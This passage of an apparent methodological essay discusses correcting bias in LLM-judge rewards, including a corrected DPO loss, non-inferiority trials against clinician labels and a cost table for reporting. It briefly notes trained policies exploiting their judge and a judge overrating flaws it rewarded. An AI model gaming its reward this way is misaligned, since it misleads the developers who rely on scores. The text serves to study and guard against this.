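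The labelled answers must be a large enough random sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 for its software, partly because earlier research found that with very few human labels, the correction can do worse than using those labels alone. In its simulations, tests on uncorrected scores found differences that did not exist, while tests on corrected scores made this error only at the intended rate.

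This correction improves a reported average but doesn't repair a reward for GRPO, because subtracting 10 points from every score leaves the advantages unchanged. Repairing the training means correcting the judge's preferences between answers. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for DPO, where the loss measures how badly the policy fits the labelled pairs:

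corrected loss = loss on many AI-labelled pairs − loss on a few other pairs with AI labels + loss on those few pairs with human labels.

The first two terms cancel on average, leaving the loss that human labels would have given. Simply mixing human labels with the judge's doesn't achieve this. If a developer added 1,000 human labels to 99,000 from a judge, the human labels would determine only 1% of the loss and most of the judge's bias would remain.

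If the human-labelled and AI-labelled answers came from different models, the program also has to reweight the human-labelled pairs. A pair counts a hundred times as much if both its answers are ten times as likely under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers as under the model that wrote the pair, so a few unusual pairs can dominate the correction. In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected policies came close to policies trained entirely on clean labels, although a model supplied the labels where human ones were unavailable. The correction moves a policy towards the views of whoever supplied the human labels, so Coyne's question about the role of annotators still applies.

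### Changing only the source of the labels

No correction formula can show whether a judge's labels are good enough to replace people's. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a direct test of this. Its example is an AI system that writes notes on medical visits and omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A judge whose rubric doesn't cover follow-up advice may pass the note, and training on the judge's verdicts could make the omission more common.

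To test a judge, developers train one model on the judge's labels and another on clinicians' labels. Everything else is the same, including the base model, cases, number of labels, training method, computing budget and evaluation. Before the test, the developers decide how much worse the judge-trained model may be, a limit called a non-inferiority margin. Without this limit, a small study could miss a serious difference and seem to show that the judge was good enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no clinical study that had made this comparison prospectively with measures independent of the judge.

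The same design would suit moral training. One policy would learn from people's verdicts on a set of answer pairs, and another from a judge's verdicts on the same pairs. Independent raters would assess both without knowing which was which. A developer might set the margin at two extra unacceptable answers per hundred and require the whole confidence interval for the difference between the policies to lie within it. A third policy, trained on another judge's verdicts, would show how much the choice of judge matters.

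At Lambert's prices, 10,000 human comparisons would cost at least $10,000, while the same number from a judge would cost less than $100. The design is harder to use when the judge scores answers during training, because people would have to rate new answers at every step.

### What to report, and what it costs

A study that uses a language model's moral verdicts as rewards could report seven things:

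| Item | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings, means of access and dates | Each can change the verdicts | Minutes of record-keeping |
| Full prompt, rubric and rule for turning replies into rewards | Small changes in wording can reverse verdicts | Almost nothing, unless the prompt is confidential |
| Repeat rate: how often the judge gives the same verdict twice | Shows how much disagreement is noise | Less than $4 for 400 repeated verdicts at under a cent each |
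| Separate policies trained with at least two judges from different families | Shows whether behaviour depends on the judge | At least twice the training cost |
| Several training seeds for each judge | Separates the judge's effect from chance | Multiplies the training cost by the number of seeds |
| Evaluation by a judge that took no part in training | The training judge may overrate the flaws it rewarded | One more round of scoring, and a model family kept in reserve |
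| Human ratings of the trained policy's answers | Shows whether the judge is still right about what the policy now writes | At least $600 for three ratings of 200 answers at a dollar each |

The exact wording of the prompt matters, so a summary of it is not enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of medical note-writing systems in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

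A study that trains policies with different judges should report each policy's results separately, because averaging them would hide how much the results depend on the judge. If the policies behave differently, the result depends on the judge, but similar behaviour doesn't rule out a bias that the judges share, even when they come from different model families.

Using more seeds makes smaller differences detectable. Averaging *k* runs per judge divides the threshold for a real effect by √k, so five runs per judge would lower the SimPO threshold calculated earlier from about 0.042 to 0.019. With two judges, that means ten training runs.

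A study of search engines shows why evaluation needs another judge. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to reorder the results of competing search systems. People judged the reordered results to be better. But when the same model evaluated them, it disagreed with people about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 when the model judged them and 0.68 to 0.72 when people did.

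The human raters should assess a random sample of answers as well as those the training judge scored highest, without seeing the judge's scores.

A developer who can't afford ten full training runs could use a smaller policy or fewer steps. The developer's report should mention the smaller policy or shorter training, because two judges can look interchangeable until the policies start exploiting them.
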